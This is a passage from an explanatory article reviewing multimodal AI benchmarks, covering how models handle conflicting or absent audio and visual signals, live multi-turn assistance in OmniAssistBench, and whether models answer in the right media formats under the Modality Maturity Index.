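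Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, while replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 and replacing the sound had almost no effect. The models evidently relied most on the text, although Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that their written descriptions may carry more information than the clips.

A model's stated confidence was not a useful warning either. Gemini 2.5 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.7% when the sources agreed and 96.9% when all three had been replaced. Asking models to reason step by step made some of them abstain less often. Gemini 2.0's accuracy on consistent AI-generated clips rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, but its abstention rate with all three sources replaced fell from 81.4% to 50.8%.

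This benchmark covers contradictory signals, but missing signals may cause different mistakes. A model that handles a muted soundtrack well could still answer wrongly when the soundtrack contradicts the video. In Asadi and colleagues' study, models described images they had never received, even though nothing in the input was contradictory.

### Reporting sounds or sights that are absent

Barking in a recording may lead a model to answer that a dog is in view when none is, or a silent dog in view may lead it to answer that there is barking. *AVI-Bench* has 250 questions on each kind of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86.4% correctly when the sound could mislead it about the picture, and 80.8% when the picture could mislead it about the sound. In a study with six people, the human scores were 97.0% and 99.5%, respectively.

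Overall ability predicts these results poorly. Phi-4-Multimodal, a small open model, scored 86.8% on the questions about the picture, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its average over the whole benchmark was half as high. It scored only 60.4% on the questions about sound. A model that tends to answer "no" can also score higher on questions about absent things, so testers should report accuracy separately for questions where the right answer is "yes" and where it is "no".

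A wrong answer doesn't prove that the other modality misled the model. The paper says most models improved when the researchers removed that modality, but its results show improvement in only 14 of 27 models on questions about the picture and 13 of 27 on questions about the sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on both. Many of Gemini's mistakes must therefore be ordinary errors in perceiving the picture or sound that the question is about.

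### Live assistance over several turns

An assistant that watches someone cook has to remember the goal, follow what the person does and decide when to speak. These skills are hard to test with recorded video, because different advice would lead the person to act differently.

*OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by telling the model which route to follow. If the person in a video makes espresso before preparing the milk, the model receives that order as a rule, so its advice should match what happens next. The team divided existing videos into successive clips and added spoken questions where a user might ask them. They also filmed three longer scenes, including a meeting with 12 participants. The benchmark has 300 videos and 685 questions, and took more than 1,000 hours of expert work.

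GPT-5 graded the open-ended answers on a scale where a partly useful answer scores at least 60. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 66.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.6 and Qwen3-Omni 51.2. On the three filmed scenes, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 44.8, compared with 68.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Only 47 questions cover those scenes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that success with short clips doesn't guarantee success in a long interaction.

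Some tasks require the model to stay silent until a particular event happens. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus did best on these, scoring 61.0 against 58.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, although it trailed Gemini by 22 points on the basic perception tasks. When the researchers removed the sound and gave four models the user's instructions as text, all four did better on the tasks that require silence. With sound, they had been treating background speech as new instructions, an error that typical benchmarks don't test for.

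The fixed route makes scoring possible, but the person in the video does the right thing even when the model gives bad advice, so Sun and colleagues can't measure whether the model would notice and correct its mistake. Measuring this would require live users or a simulated environment.

### Answers in forms other than text

All the tests above accept text answers, but some requests need an answer in another format. For example, someone who asks how to pronounce an animal's name needs to hear it. For *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), Patel, Hupkes and Strader wrote 893 requests that call for answers in text, images, audio, video, documents or a combination of up to three of these.

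Their main score measures only whether a model returns the right forms, whatever the quality of the content. For each request, precision is the share of returned forms that the user needed, and recall is the share of needed forms that the model returned. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One crochet learner's request calls for a video, still images and a spoken pronunciation. A model that returns only text and an image has a precision of 1, because unneeded text isn't penalized, and a recall of 1/3, so its score for that request is 0.5.

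Of the five models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 34.9 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, 15.6. Understanding the input was not enough to score well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interface accepted 92% of the requests, but the model scored only 25.4 because it mostly replied in text.

These low scores reflect the available interfaces more than the models' judgement. The researchers supplied no tools for making images, sound or video, and only GPT-5.4 could make images itself. None could make sound or video. The other models could get credit for non-text forms mainly by linking to existing material. In a separate run, a partly different set of models had such tools and produced 71% of the required forms.

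Patel and colleagues also wanted to use a model to judge whether the content was right, based on written criteria. On 1,499 outputs from the run with tools, the model's judgments matched people's 70.8% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. The model often approved an edited image or video that no longer matched the original. Until automatic grading improves, people will have to check whether a generated picture or recording does what the user wanted.
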